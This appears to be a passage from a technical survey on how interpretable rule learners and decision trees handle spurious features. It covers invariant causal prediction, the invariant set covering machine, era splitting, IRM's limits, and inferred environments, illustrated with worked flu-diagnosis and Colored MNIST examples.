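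Asthma is an awkward example of a spurious feature because it does affect the risk of death, but the direction of the measured relation depends on how hospitals treat asthmatics. Removing asthma from the model therefore makes it rate asthmatics as average patients, which still understates the risk for anyone who would go untreated. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The experts would have to judge how much to raise it, since the records mostly show asthmatics who received intensive care. Either correction would count as a mistake in a test on a random split, because the held-out patients received the same care.

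Two decades later, they returned to 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. Their model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features, and a reader can inspect or delete each one. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared on these patients, with an AUC of 0.857. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two like it, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these two groups of patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and say that the terms need investigation and probably repair. The original team had readable models and doctors to consult, but had not recognised either problem.

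The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted common knowledge. In the abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker recalls that nobody needed medical training to question it. When asked at the next project meeting, the doctors judged that it was probably a true pattern in the data. The rule "respiratory-clinic stamp → flu" would not raise the same doubts, because it sounds sensible and a doctor who has worked only at hospital A has seen it hold for years.

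Readers can also wrongly reject a rule because it surprises them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that unusual model behaviour may be clinically valid and merely rare, so domain experts often have to judge each case. Even experts may not be able to tell. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement and changes in treatment as possible reasons, but they can't rule out overfitting or a correlation with an unmeasured variable.

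### Removing a condition after finding it

A reader who spots the spurious condition S may have to accept a longer rule to get rid of it. In the three-literal task, where the label is A AND B AND C, a learner capped at two literals returns S AND A. Deleting S leaves the rule A, which scores 62.5%, far below the 87.5% from always answering "no". Searching again without S under the same cap gives A AND B, which does no better than always answering "no". The learner needs a third literal to improve on that score.

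Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, encounter the same difficulty in image models that first detect readable concepts, such as "beach", and then predict from those. They describe two ways that removal can fail. The model may have relied so heavily on the removed concept that it performs badly without it, or the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information. In a hospital table, a ward number or the name of a referring doctor could still carry information from the removed stamp.

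Their remedy is to retrain after the removal, with a weight on each training example. They score every example for the concepts that the expert rejected, then shuffle the labels to make a copy of the data in which those concepts and the label are unrelated. They train a classifier to tell the copy from the original, and each example's weight is the classifier's odds that it came from the copy. At hospital A, stamped flu patients make up 45% of the records and would make up 25% of a shuffled copy, so each gets a weight of about 0.56. Flu patients without a stamp make up only 5% of the records and would also make up 25% of the copy, so each gets a weight of 5. In the reweighted data, the stamp no longer predicts flu.

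Very large weights make training unstable, so the method also alters some images to create more examples of the rare combinations. On image benchmarks with known spurious correlations, it raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original models. One expert's yes-or-no verdict on each concept can therefore improve worst-group accuracy substantially without environment labels, if the expert rejects the right concepts.

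### How well people read models

Someone who can read a rule may still be unable to tell which of its conditions matter. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that a path through a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many features that its prediction does not need. The earlier tree with S at its root is a small example, since a reader would have to check both branches to find out that S was harmless there.

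Experiments with people give little reason to rely on inspection alone, though those described here measured how people use readable models and did not ask them to find a hidden spurious feature. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports a series of randomized, pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This counts directly against the inspection argument, which assumes that people who understand a model will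 also catch its errors.

*AtomEx* (2026) tested whether people could learn an image classifier's behaviour from a scorecard, a short list of visible features with whole-number points. The reported statistics imply 30 participants. For each of three tasks (recognising prairie chickens, beagles and school buses), they studied the scorecard and six solved examples, then predicted the classifier's yes-or-no answer for eight new photographs. They were right on 60.4% of the photographs (95% confidence interval 56.1% to 64.7%). On photographs where the scorecard disagreed with the classifier, they were right only 30.0% of the time, because they followed the scorecard. Rules distilled from a neural network, like those in *NeuroRule*, can also disagree with the network, so a doctor may approve the short rule while the hospital runs a network that uses the stamp.

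## The view that a rule must hold in every labelled environment

Researchers who compare environments keep track of which environment each example came from, and they allow a learner to use only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Records from hospital B would show that the respiratory-clinic stamp is spurious, so nobody would have to spot it by reading the rule.

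Testing one feature at a time doesn't always work, because a true cause can look unstable when another cause is left out of the test, as fever and cough did without chills and body aches. The oldest method in this family therefore tests sets of features.

### Testing every set of features

Peters and colleagues call their method invariant causal prediction (ICP). It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the label has the same distribution given those features in all environments.
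2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
3. Return only the features that belong to every subset kept.

The full set of direct causes is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If this set passes, no feature outside it can belong to every subset that passes. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, every returned feature is a true cause, even if the tests of other subsets give wrong results.

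An empty answer always satisfies this guarantee, which does not cover how many causes ICP finds. In the flu example, half the patients at each hospital have flu, so the empty set passes the test and ICP returns no causes. It also returns none on Colored MNIST, where the two labels are equally common in both training environments. With a single environment, the answer is empty by design.

ICP can find all the causes only if the environments disturb the features enough. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that it is enough to intervene on each feature separately, or to have a single second environment that randomly disturbs the noise in all of them. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes. Merging two environments can shrink it, but the guarantee still holds. People can also create environments by splitting one dataset on a variable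 that the label does not affect. In the flu data, they could split on admission date but not on the ward a patient went to after diagnosis.

Features that record nearly the same thing cause another kind of empty answer. Heinze-Deml and colleagues, who extended ICP from linear to nonlinear relations, found this in their fertility data. Three sets passed: under-five mortality alone; infant mortality with imports and urban population; and infant mortality with education spending, exports and GDP per capita. No feature appears in all three, because the two mortality rates are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. The researchers also report "defining sets", minimal groups that share at least one member with every accepted set. The two mortality rates form such a group, so at least one of them is probably a cause of fertility, but the researchers can't tell which from these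 data.

The number of tests doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Peters and colleagues suggest stopping as soon as the empty set passes, or as soon as the accepted sets have no member in common, since the answer is then empty. A search can return a non-empty answer only after testing every subset, unless the user assumes a maximum number of causes or first discards features that do not help prediction on the pooled data.

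### Growing a conjunction one leaf at a time

Godon and colleagues avoid the search over subsets by assuming that the true rule is a single conjunction. Their algorithm, the Invariant Causal Set Covering Machine, adapts an older greedy learner, the set covering machine. That learner scores each candidate condition by

utility = (negative examples ruled out) − p · (positive examples ruled out),

where p sets how much it costs to lose a positive. It adds the condition with the highest utility, removes the examples that fail it, and repeats the process on the rest. It can learn a disjunction in the same way, because the negation of a disjunction is a conjunction of negations.

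A conjunction built in this order is a decision tree with one branch. Each condition creates a negative leaf for the examples that met all the earlier conditions but fail this one, and the examples that meet every condition end up in a single positive leaf. Godon and colleagues add tests at these leaves:

1. For each candidate, gather the examples that would fall into its new negative leaf. Discard the candidate if a chi-squared test at the 5% level finds that the label depends on the environment there.
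2. Add the remaining candidate with the highest utility.
3. Run the same test on the positive leaf. Stop if it finds no dependence on the environment, and otherwise return to step 1.
4. Optionally, prune the finished rule by removing any feature without which the label is still independent of the environment.

On Colored MNIST, the rule "red → label 1" puts the green images into the negative leaf. Label 0 makes up 80% of the green images in the first training environment and 90% in the second, and label 1 makes up the same shares of the red images. With about 200 green images from each environment, the test has an 80% chance of detecting this difference and discarding colour. With 50 from each, the chance falls to about 29%. If the test misses the difference, the learner selects colour because it has higher utility.

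The digit passes because label 1 makes up 25% of the low digits and 75% of the high digits in both environments. The search therefore stops and returns the digit rule, whereas ICP would return nothing. Pruning in step 4 would delete the rule's only condition, because the label is independent of the environment even without the digit. This step relies on the assumption that environments change how common the causes are, which they don't in Colored MNIST.

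### The simulation

Godon and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with two environments of 10,000 examples each. The label is positive when two yes-or-no causes are both true, except that a random 5% of labels are flipped. The first cause is true for 10% of examples in one environment and 50% in the other, and the second cause is true for 50% and 30%, respectively. Another feature is an effect of the label. It copies the label 95% of the time and otherwise records the example's environment. This feature matches the label in about 97.7% of the examples, while the true rule matches it in 95%. The remaining features are coin flips.

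The published probabilities are enough to work out what a learner would see at the first step, on average:

| Candidate | Negatives ruled out | Positives ruled out | Utility (p = 1) | Positives in its leaf, by environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 13,300 | 700 | 12,600 | 5% and 5% |
| Second cause | 11,400 | 600 | 10,800 | 5% and 5% |
| Effect of the label | 16,793 | 48 | 16,745 | 0.5% and 0% |
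| Coin flip | 8,600 | 1,400 | 7,200 | 9.5% and 18.5% |

The effect rules out the most negatives and the fewest positives, so an ordinary set covering machine picks it whatever the value of p. The leaf test discards both the effect and the coin flips. The learner then adds the first cause to the rule. Among the 6,000 examples left, 50% are positive in one environment and 32% in the other, so the search continues. After the learner adds the second cause, 95% of the remaining examples are positive in each environment, and the search stops.

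Ordinary set covering machines and decision trees did not rely only on the causes in any of 100 runs. The new algorithm relied only on them in 96 to 99 runs with one to seven coin-flip features, and in 86 to 96 runs with 10 to 200. ICP did equally well with up to five, but succeeded in only 9 runs with six and in none with seven. Its recall dropped while its precision stayed stable, so it failed mostly by leaving out true causes rather than by naming false ones. Godon and colleagues suspect that its tests lose power as they condition on more features.

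The simulation favours the new method because the data satisfy all its assumptions and contain only one misleading feature. Adding 200 coin flips tests whether the learner can ignore irrelevant features, not whether it can reject 200 spurious ones. Rejecting the effect also depends on about 48 positive examples in one leaf. With 1,000 examples per environment, that leaf would have about five, and the test would reject the effect only about half the time.

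### Why the conjunctive form makes the search fast

If one cause in a conjunction is false, the conjunction is false. Any positive label must then come from label noise, which is assumed to be the same in every environment. A real cause therefore passes the leaf test on its own, before the learner has found the others. Later conditions divide only the examples that met the earlier ones, so they never change a leaf that the learner has already tested.

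A rule with ten conditions has 11 leaves to check, while ten yes-or-no values have 1,024 combinations. The running time is proportional to the product of the number of examples, the number of candidates and the maximum rule length. In the largest simulation, the 203 features have about 10⁶¹ subsets but give 406 literals to test at each step.

Phua's flu rule lacks this property because it joins two clauses with OR. Some patients without a fever have flu by satisfying the other clause. If the share of such patients differs between hospitals, the test will reject fever given a large enough sample. It can reject the other three symptoms for the same reason.

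### Trees that score each environment separately

Other researchers change how a decision tree scores its splits. DeLise (2024), in *Era Splitting*, works with boosted trees, which add up many small trees, and calls environments "eras". His first method, era splitting, calculates the usual gain of a split separately in each era j:

gainⱼ = ½ · [ G_L² / (n_L + λ) + G_R² / (n_R + λ) − G² / (n + λ) ]

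G is the sum of the current prediction errors in a node, n is the number of examples there, and λ is a constant that shrinks the scores of small nodes. L and R mark the two new nodes, and symbols without a subscript belong to the node being split. The gains from the different eras are then combined into one score:

score = Σⱼ gainⱼ · exp(α · gainⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(α · gainⱼ)

With α = 0, the default, this is the average gain. As α becomes more negative, it approaches the gain in the worst era. (This α is not the significance level.) DeLise proves that at that limit, every split the tree makes reduces the error in every era. Ordinary trees can make splits that don't. In his four-point example, the best split on the pooled data separates one era from the other, so it doesn't reduce the error within either.

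Gain is the same whichever side of a split has the higher values, so a feature that reverses can still score well in every era. Directional era splitting replaces gain with the agreement between directions:

agreement = | Σⱼ sign(v_Lⱼ − v_Rⱼ) | / M

Here v_Lⱼ and v_Rⱼ are the average values on the two sides in era j, and M is the number of eras. The result is 1 if the same side is higher in every era and 0 if each side is higher in half of them.

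The two earlier examples show how much these criteria differ from the leaf test. The gains below are in bits, to match the earlier figures.

| Criterion | Clinic stamp | Colour in Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the worst environment | 0.12, so still a useful split | 0.28, ahead of the digit's 0.19 |
| Agreement in direction | 0, the lowest possible | 1, tied with the digit |
| Leaf test, with enough data | Rejected | Rejected |

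Era splitting would still choose colour, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments. Directional era splitting penalises reversals but not changes in strength, and colour reverses only in the test environment. A learner has to compare the rates to detect the change from 80% to 90%.

DeLise's synthetic experiments have more environments and larger changes. In the main one, two of 18 inputs trace a pair of interlocking spirals, one for each label. The other 16 place the labels in two easily separated clusters that move from era to era, and become random noise at test time. The best ordinary boosted model scored 52% on the test data, about the same as guessing. The best model scored 88% with era splitting and 96% with directional era splitting. DeLise picked each best model by its test score, which exaggerates all three figures, but the ordinary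 model had the same advantage. In a simpler problem, where each era shifts a noisy sine wave up or down, the mean squared errors differed little, at 1.79 for the ordinary model, 1.71 for era splitting and 1.75 for directional era splitting.

Invariant Random Forest, by Liao and colleagues (2024), lies between these criteria and the leaf test. As DeLise describes it, the method keeps the ordinary splitting score but adds a penalty when the predicted values in the new nodes differ between environments. This would penalise colour, though a weak penalty might not outweigh colour's higher gain. Like the era criteria, the method does not assume that the true rule is a conjunction, but it also lacks the set covering algorithm's theorem about which features end up in the rule.

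### Too few environments, or environments too alike

When the environments provide no information, as when all the data come from hospital A, ICP returns an empty set, but the set covering algorithm still returns a rule. Its leaf tests have nothing to compare, so they reject no candidate and stop the search after the first condition. If the stamp has the highest utility, the algorithm returns "stamp → flu", which an ordinary greedy learner might also choose. This result is worse than no answer for a practitioner who mistakes it for a tested rule.

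Two environments help little if they barely differ. If colour matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other, the leaf test would need about 900 examples per environment for 80% power, compared with 200 if the second figure were 90%. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a similar relationship for a linear model in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* The sample size needed grows with 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments change the spurious features, so halving γ quadruples the data needed. In their synthetic tests, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, a tenfold increase in sample size raised that share from 70% to 100%.

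A learner cannot detect a spurious feature that has been stable in every environment so far, however much data it has. The antiviral drug that both hospitals prescribe for flu passes every test described here, so the set covering algorithm would return it as a perfect one-literal rule. The algorithm's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the environment also influences the label's effects.

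A shortage of environments is an even greater problem for IRM, which looks for one classifier that is optimal in every environment. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyse data in which some hidden features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and d unstable features do not. Even with unlimited examples from each environment, a linear version of IRM is certain to ignore the unstable features only if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, it can usually combine unstable features into one that looks stable.

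For instance, suppose that flu patients at hospital A are 1 unit higher than other patients on one measurement and 3 units higher on another. At hospital B the differences are 3 and 1, and the amount of noise is the same at both hospitals. Each measurement is unstable, but the sum is 4 units higher for flu patients at both hospitals. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's condition, and adding the sum to the stable features lowers the training error. At a third hospital, where flu patients are 2 units lower on both measurements, the sum is lower for flu patients instead of higher.

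The set covering algorithm avoids this problem because it tests each literal separately and doesn't add measurements together, unless their sum is supplied as a feature. Two environments can therefore be enough to reject any number of spurious features, as long as every one of them changes between the two and the tests detect each change. If ten spurious features each had an independent 80% chance of rejection, the algorithm would reject all ten only 11% of the time.

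Nonlinear models can also fail in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on examples resembling the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all others. On the training data it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal invariant predictor, and IRM's penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment it uses the unstable features, and if their relation to the label has reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. A large tree could do something similar by testing whether a record resembles the training data and using a different rule in each branch, but a single conjunction of simple literals has no second branch to hold another rule.

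### Weak tests

All these tests count a failure to find a difference as evidence that none exists, which it is not. When a test misses a difference, ICP's answer tends to shrink, because each wrong set that survives can remove true causes from the intersection. The set covering algorithm can make worse mistakes. Godon and colleagues explain that a missed difference in a negative leaf can let an effect of the label into the rule, one in the positive leaf can end the search too early, and one during pruning can delete a true cause. False alarms do less harm, because the learner reconsiders a wrongly discarded cause at the next step.

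The test for a new condition also covers only the examples that fail the condition. Suppose hospital B stamped 95% of flu records and 55% of the others. The flu rate among unstamped patients would be 10% at both hospitals, so the stamp would pass the test, even though the rate among stamped patients would be 90% at A and 63% at B. The difference among stamped patients would prevent the search from stopping there, but the stamp would already be in the rule. Pruning could remove it later if the learner had found all the causes by then.

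ICP recovers the true causes poorly even when their number is moderate. Heinze-Deml and colleagues measured the overlap between the returned set and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, and found at most about 0.1 for a label with three causes. When the features are continuous, no test of invariance can be both valid and useful without assumptions about how they affect the label. Yes-or-no features avoid this problem because the test only has to compare rates in groups, but the problem returns if a learner applies a threshold to a continuous cause. For example, patients above the median glucose level may have much higher levels at one hospital than at another, so the condition "glucose above the median" can look unstable even if glucose affects the label the same way everywhere.

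### Environments that affect the label

All the exact tests assume that the environment does not change the label directly. Suppose doctors at hospital A wrongly record flu in 2% of healthy patients and doctors at hospital B in 5%. With about 590 healthy patients per hospital in a leaf, the test has an 80% chance of rejecting a true cause. Collecting more records makes this rejection more likely, because the hospitals' error rates really do differ.

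According to Peters and colleagues, ICP usually returns fewer causes under such a violation, rather than false ones. The set covering algorithm has no similar protection. Once it has discarded the true causes, it selects the best of the remaining features, which may include a spurious one whose leaf rates happen to match. Assuming a conjunction doesn't help, because the argument that a true cause passes on its own depends on equal noise in every environment.

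The looser criteria for trees can work where an exact test fails. In DeLise's sine-wave problem, each era shifts the label, so an exact test would reject even the true cause. Era splitting can still find the sine curve because it compares examples only within an era, where they all have the same shift.

### How hard the search is in general

Unless P = NP, better algorithms cannot entirely remove ICP's computational problem. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists is NP-hard even with two environments, so no polynomial-time algorithm could decide every case. The problem remains NP-hard, under a randomized reduction, when the data identify the right set uniquely.

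Zhou and colleagues (2026) study the trade-off between data and computation. They construct two-environment problems in which an exhaustive search finds the one invariant direction from a polynomial number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it even approximately. The proof assumes that a certain sparse-signal recovery problem is hard, and they do not derive this assumption from an established hardness result. The gap was milder in their experiments. On synthetic data designed to contain many nearly invariant alternatives, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy.

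These results describe worst cases, and Zhou and colleagues list several structures that make the search tractable. In one, simple statistics such as correlations vary between environments for spurious features but not for invariant ones, so a learner can screen each feature separately. The set covering algorithm relies on a similar shortcut, since each true condition in a conjunction passes its own leaf test.

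A learner can use the same shortcut for a rule with several clauses if it treats each whole clause as a candidate. For flu, it would test "fever AND cough" as a single condition and join the accepted conditions with OR. The number of possible clauses grows quickly with their length, so the method is fast only if the true clauses are short.

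## The view that causal knowledge or inferred groups can replace environment labels

Comparing environments requires environment labels, which many tables lack. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) write in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that the labels are often missing because they are hard to obtain or because privacy limits keep them out of the data. Sometimes there are too many candidate labels. A medical image may come with a device number, a department and a hospital, and it is unclear which should define the environments.

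Researchers have tried three substitutes for environment labels when the data is pooled. They add causal knowledge, reweight the examples so that features no longer predict one another, or guess the environments from a first model's mistakes.

### Penalising features that a causal graph marks as unstable

Du and colleagues, who explained why boosted rules collapsed after a shift, assume that an expert can draw part of the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and can say which variables might behave differently in a new environment. Direct causes of the label then count as invariant if nothing intervenes on the label itself. A feature counts as variant if an intervention can break the path from the label to that feature. In the flu example, the diagnosis determines the ward and the ward determines the stamp. Hospitals choose their own ward policies, so the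 stamp is variant.

The learner doesn't delete variant features, because a hard cut could discard useful information. It lowers the score of rules that use them:

quality(r) = (p + 1)/(p + n + 2) − λ · β_s

The first term is the earlier score of a rule r that covers p positive and n negative examples. The mask value β_s is 0 if feature s is invariant. If s is variant, β_s is a random number between 0 and 1 whose centre depends on how informative s is compared with the invariant features. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

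In the earlier three-literal task, the spurious pair S AND A outscored A AND B by about 0.25. A penalty on S reverses their order only if it exceeds that gap. The expert therefore has to get both the graph and λ right.

On the paper's own synthetic data, the penalty helped a good deal. The unpenalised rules listed earlier covered at most 20% of the positives after the shift. Five rules learned with the penalty covered 56% to 80% in training and 50% to 71% at test, although two of them still use a variant feature. The comparison is rough because the two sets of test figures may come from different mixes of environments. The set-up is also puzzling, because the paper describes mixing all the features together with a matrix but calls x1 to x5 invariant, which they could not be if each contained part of every feature.

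The "small invariant margin" benchmark is harder. Each invariant feature is centred at 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other. Each spurious feature is centred at μ and −μ, with μ redrawn for each environment, so the gap between labels is usually much wider than for the invariant features but can change size or direction between environments. The ordinary ensemble reached 100% accuracy in training and scored close to chance on the test data.

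Du and colleagues report a substantial improvement with the graph penalty, but the rules they list did much worse at test than in training. In training, the rules covered 91% to 98% of the positives and at most 6% of the negatives. At test, they covered 55% to 68% of the positives and 27% to 33% of the negatives, so each rule's accuracy was 62% to 71% if positives and negatives are equally common. All five rules use x6. If the features are numbered as in the first experiment, x6 is a variant feature that the penalty was too weak to remove.

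### Penalising uneven losses within a group

A graph of the columns is no help when every column mixes stable and unstable information, as the pixels of a coloured digit do. For such data, Du and colleagues attach an artificial identifier to each example and put examples with the same identifier and the same label into one group. The learner should do about equally well on all members of a group, so the penalty is the average variance of the loss within groups:

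C = (1/q) · Σⱼ (1/|Gⱼ|) · Σ_{i in Gⱼ} (lossᵢ − average loss in Gⱼ)²

quality(r) = (p + 1)/(p + n + 2) − λ · C

There are q groups G₁ to G_q, and lossᵢ is exp(−yᵢ · F(xᵢ)), where the label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and F is the ensemble with rule r added. Because the loss is exponential, the learner can update it for each candidate rule by multiplying the old loss by one new factor.

In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose the first rule in the ensemble gets a weight of 0.5. About 85% of the sevens whose recorded label is 1 are red. The rule "red → label 1" gives the red images in this group a loss of 0.61 and the green ones a loss of 1.65, so the variance within the group is 0.14. A rule based on the digit gives every image in the group the same loss, so the variance is zero. Before the penalty, the colour rule scores 0.85 and the digit rule 0.75. With λ = 1, the colour rule falls to 0.71 while the digit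 rule stays at 0.75, so the learner picks the digit rule.

Du and colleagues found that λ = 3 restricted the use of unstable features on Colored MNIST more than λ = 1 did. They also report better robustness on "small invariant margin" with five, seven and ten environments, where a standard boosting classifier scored 54%, 30% and 53%. They show the accuracies of the penalised ensembles only as plotted curves.

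The method avoids environment labels, but these tests replaced them with an annotation that reveals more than the labels would. For "small invariant margin", Du and colleagues built the group identifier from the invariant features in the program that generated the data. For Colored MNIST, they used the digit in each image. A practitioner who knew either of these could train on it directly and would hardly need protection from the spurious features. Repeat records of the same patients might supply natural groups, but only if the spurious feature varied across each patient's records.

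### Reweighting examples so that features stop predicting one another

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning under Agnostic Distribution Shift*, need neither a graph of causes nor any groups. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, and a rule learner looks for chains of links that imply another link:

isMarriedTo(x, z) AND isCitizenOf(z, y) → isCitizenOf(x, y)

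The part before the arrow is the rule's body and the part after it is the head. If the training facts describe many journalists and few footballers, the learner sees plenty of chains that are typical of journalists and misjudges the others. The authors' system, StableRule, tries to correct for this without knowing anybody's profession:

1. It samples chains by random walks through the graph. Whenever a direct link also joins the start of the walk to the current entity, it records the chain as a body and the link as a head.
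2. A neural network turns each body into a vector of d numbers, Z₁ to Z_d.
3. StableRule gives each sample a weight, chosen to make these numbers as nearly independent of one another as possible.
4. The network learns to predict heads from bodies, with each sample counted according to its weight.

The weights in step 3 minimise

sum over i ≠ j and powers a, b of [ avg(Zᵢᵃ · Zⱼᵇ) − avg(Zᵢᵃ) · avg(Zⱼᵇ) ]²

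where avg is a weighted average. The ideal weight for a sample is the frequency its combination of values would have if the numbers were independent, divided by its actual frequency.

The same idea would neutralise the stamp in hospital A's records. One column would record whether a patient's symptoms satisfy Phua's rule. Reweighting the records to make this column independent of the stamp gives the same weights as Enouen and Galhotra's method, but without needing an expert to identify the stamp as the problem first. After reweighting, the stamp carries no information about the symptoms, and therefore none about the diagnosis.

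This worked because the symptoms determine the diagnosis. The method would fail on Colored MNIST, where the labels are noisy. Making colour independent of the digit leaves colour matching the label 80% of the time and the digit only 65%, so a one-literal learner would still choose colour. Weights that depend only on the features can't change how the label depends on all the features together. Liu and colleagues address the case where that dependence is stable and only how often each combination of features occurs shifts. Yu and colleagues found that in tabular data the dependence itself often changes.

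The experiments cover seven knowledge graphs. In DBLP, a graph of publications, the task was to infer a paper's authors. Liu and colleagues split the test papers by the authors' country (the United States, China, Germany, France or Japan). StableRule performed better and more stably than every competitor, and methods tended to do worst on the Chinese and French groups. For the other six graphs, the researchers clustered the test queries into five groups of roughly equal size by the kinds of chain that connect each query to its answer.

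The table shows mean reciprocal rank as a percentage, where reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. NCRL was the strongest earlier rule learner on all six graphs. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Graph | NCRL | StableRule | Best method of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 87.2 ± 1.6 | 88.9 ± 0.6 | 93.9 |
| Kinship | 64.3 ± 7.4 | 66.0 ± 5.7 | 74.5 |
| UMLS | 74.7 ± 4.0 | 75.9 ± 3.9 | 80.2 |
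| WN18RR | 49.0 ± 6.4 | 51.0 ± 6.0 | 53.9 |
| FB15K-237 | 38.8 ± 3.8 | 41.2 ± 2.4 | 41.2 (StableRule) |
| YAGO3-10 | 38.3 ± 4.9 | 40.3 ± 4.3 | 40.4 |

The gains over NCRL are consistent but small, and they are weak evidence of resistance to shifts, because clustering the test queries doesn't alter the training data and averaging over five similar-sized parts of a test set nearly reproduces the ordinary score. StableRule led NCRL by 2.4 points on FB15K-237 and 1.9 on YAGO3-10 with the clustering, and by 2.2 and 1.6 without it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be a general improvement in accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage without clustering mainly to less selection bias in the sampled chains. Removing the reweighting lowered the score by about two points on each of these graphs, nearly the whole lead over NCRL.

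In a harder test, the training and test sets shared no entities, and StableRule's lead over NCRL grew to between 3.1 and 4.6 points on the three graphs tested.

Liu and colleagues also argue that their rules use more fundamental properties. To infer where someone lives, StableRule uses the location of their workplace, while NCRL uses the location of the university they graduated from. But to infer where a place is, NCRL learned that if x is in z and z is in y, then x is in y, which is true everywhere. StableRule instead learned that a place is located wherever its neighbour is, which is false when a border separates the two.

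### Inferring environments from a first model's mistakes

Creager and colleagues try to recover the missing environment labels. Their method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), first trains an ordinary model. It then keeps that model fixed and divides the training examples between two environments to maximize the IRM penalty. Finally, it uses the inferred labels to train a new model from scratch with a method that needs environment labels.

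If the first model is very confident, the division can amount to separating the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. In Colored MNIST, where the first model mostly follows colour, colour then matches the label for every example in one environment and none in the other, a much starker contrast than the 80% and 90% in the original environments. The digit matches the label 75% of the time in both.

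| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Inferred environments | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Toxic online comments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Census incomes, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | not given |

The bird and comment tasks used Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The census task most resembles the data rule learners usually work with. Creager and colleagues altered a table of 48,842 people so that race and sex predicted income in the training data, then reversed the relation in the test data. They call their results an optimistic view of invariant learning because every method benefited from settings tuned on limited validation data.

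EIIL's success depends on what the first model learned. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which changes how well the digit predicts the label. When more than 20% of labels were flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. When fewer than 10% were flipped, the digit was a better predictor than colour, so the first model learned the digit, and EIIL failed while ordinary training did well. When they supplied a first model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

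A rule learner would face the same gamble. Suppose its first rule, learned from hospital A, is "stamp → flu". Splitting the records by that rule's mistakes gives one group in which the stamp is always right and one in which it is always wrong. A leaf test like Godon and colleagues' would then reject the stamp, even though all the data came from one hospital. But if the first rule is "fever → flu", the same procedure makes fever look spurious. If the first rule is Phua's, it makes no mistakes, so there is no second group.

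No published study appears to have given inferred environments to a rule learner. *A step towards the applicability of algorithms based on invariant causal learning* (2023) comes close, but it uses a decision tree to create environments for ICP, not to learn the final rule. Du and colleagues adapted a related method, Just Train Twice, to boosted rules as a baseline. This method trains a second model that gives more weight to the first model's errors. Creager and colleagues liken this way of splitting the data to their own, but the second model is an ordinary classifier with no invariance requirement. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) doesn't use inferred environments either. It trains trees to perform as well as possible under the worst-case shift of the training data.

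### When inferred groups are good enough

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two conditions that inferred groups must meet. It assumes that the spurious and invariant features are independent once the label is known, as the stamp and the symptoms are at hospital A.

Their "falsity exposure" condition requires every useful spurious pattern to change between groups. If one of them predicts the label equally well in all groups, an invariant learner will keep it. "Label balance" requires labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. Otherwise, even a predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint can depend on spurious features.

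The right-or-wrong split satisfies both conditions in Colored MNIST, but a second spurious feature is enough to make it fail. Suppose colour and a small patch in the image both predict the label, but colour is more reliable. The first model relies on colour, so its mistakes show only that colour is unreliable. The patch matches the label equally often in both groups, so the final model relies on it. Records from hospital A could have the same problem if, besides the stamp, they contained a billing code that matched the diagnosis less closely than the stamp does.

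Chen and colleagues built this case from MNIST. The best possible test score was 75%. With settings chosen on data like the training set, EIIL scored 50.6%, the same as ordinary training. Their own method, SCILL, scored 62.5%. It divides the examples by the first model's predictions until those predictions are only weakly related to the label within each group, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. They prove that this is sufficient if the first model is the best possible one that uses only spurious features, which ordinary training seldom guarantees.

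The language test gave a similar ranking. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, after training on data in which shared words were a misleading clue. On a test set where that clue fails, ordinary training scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. EIIL's groups were badly unbalanced here. The ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

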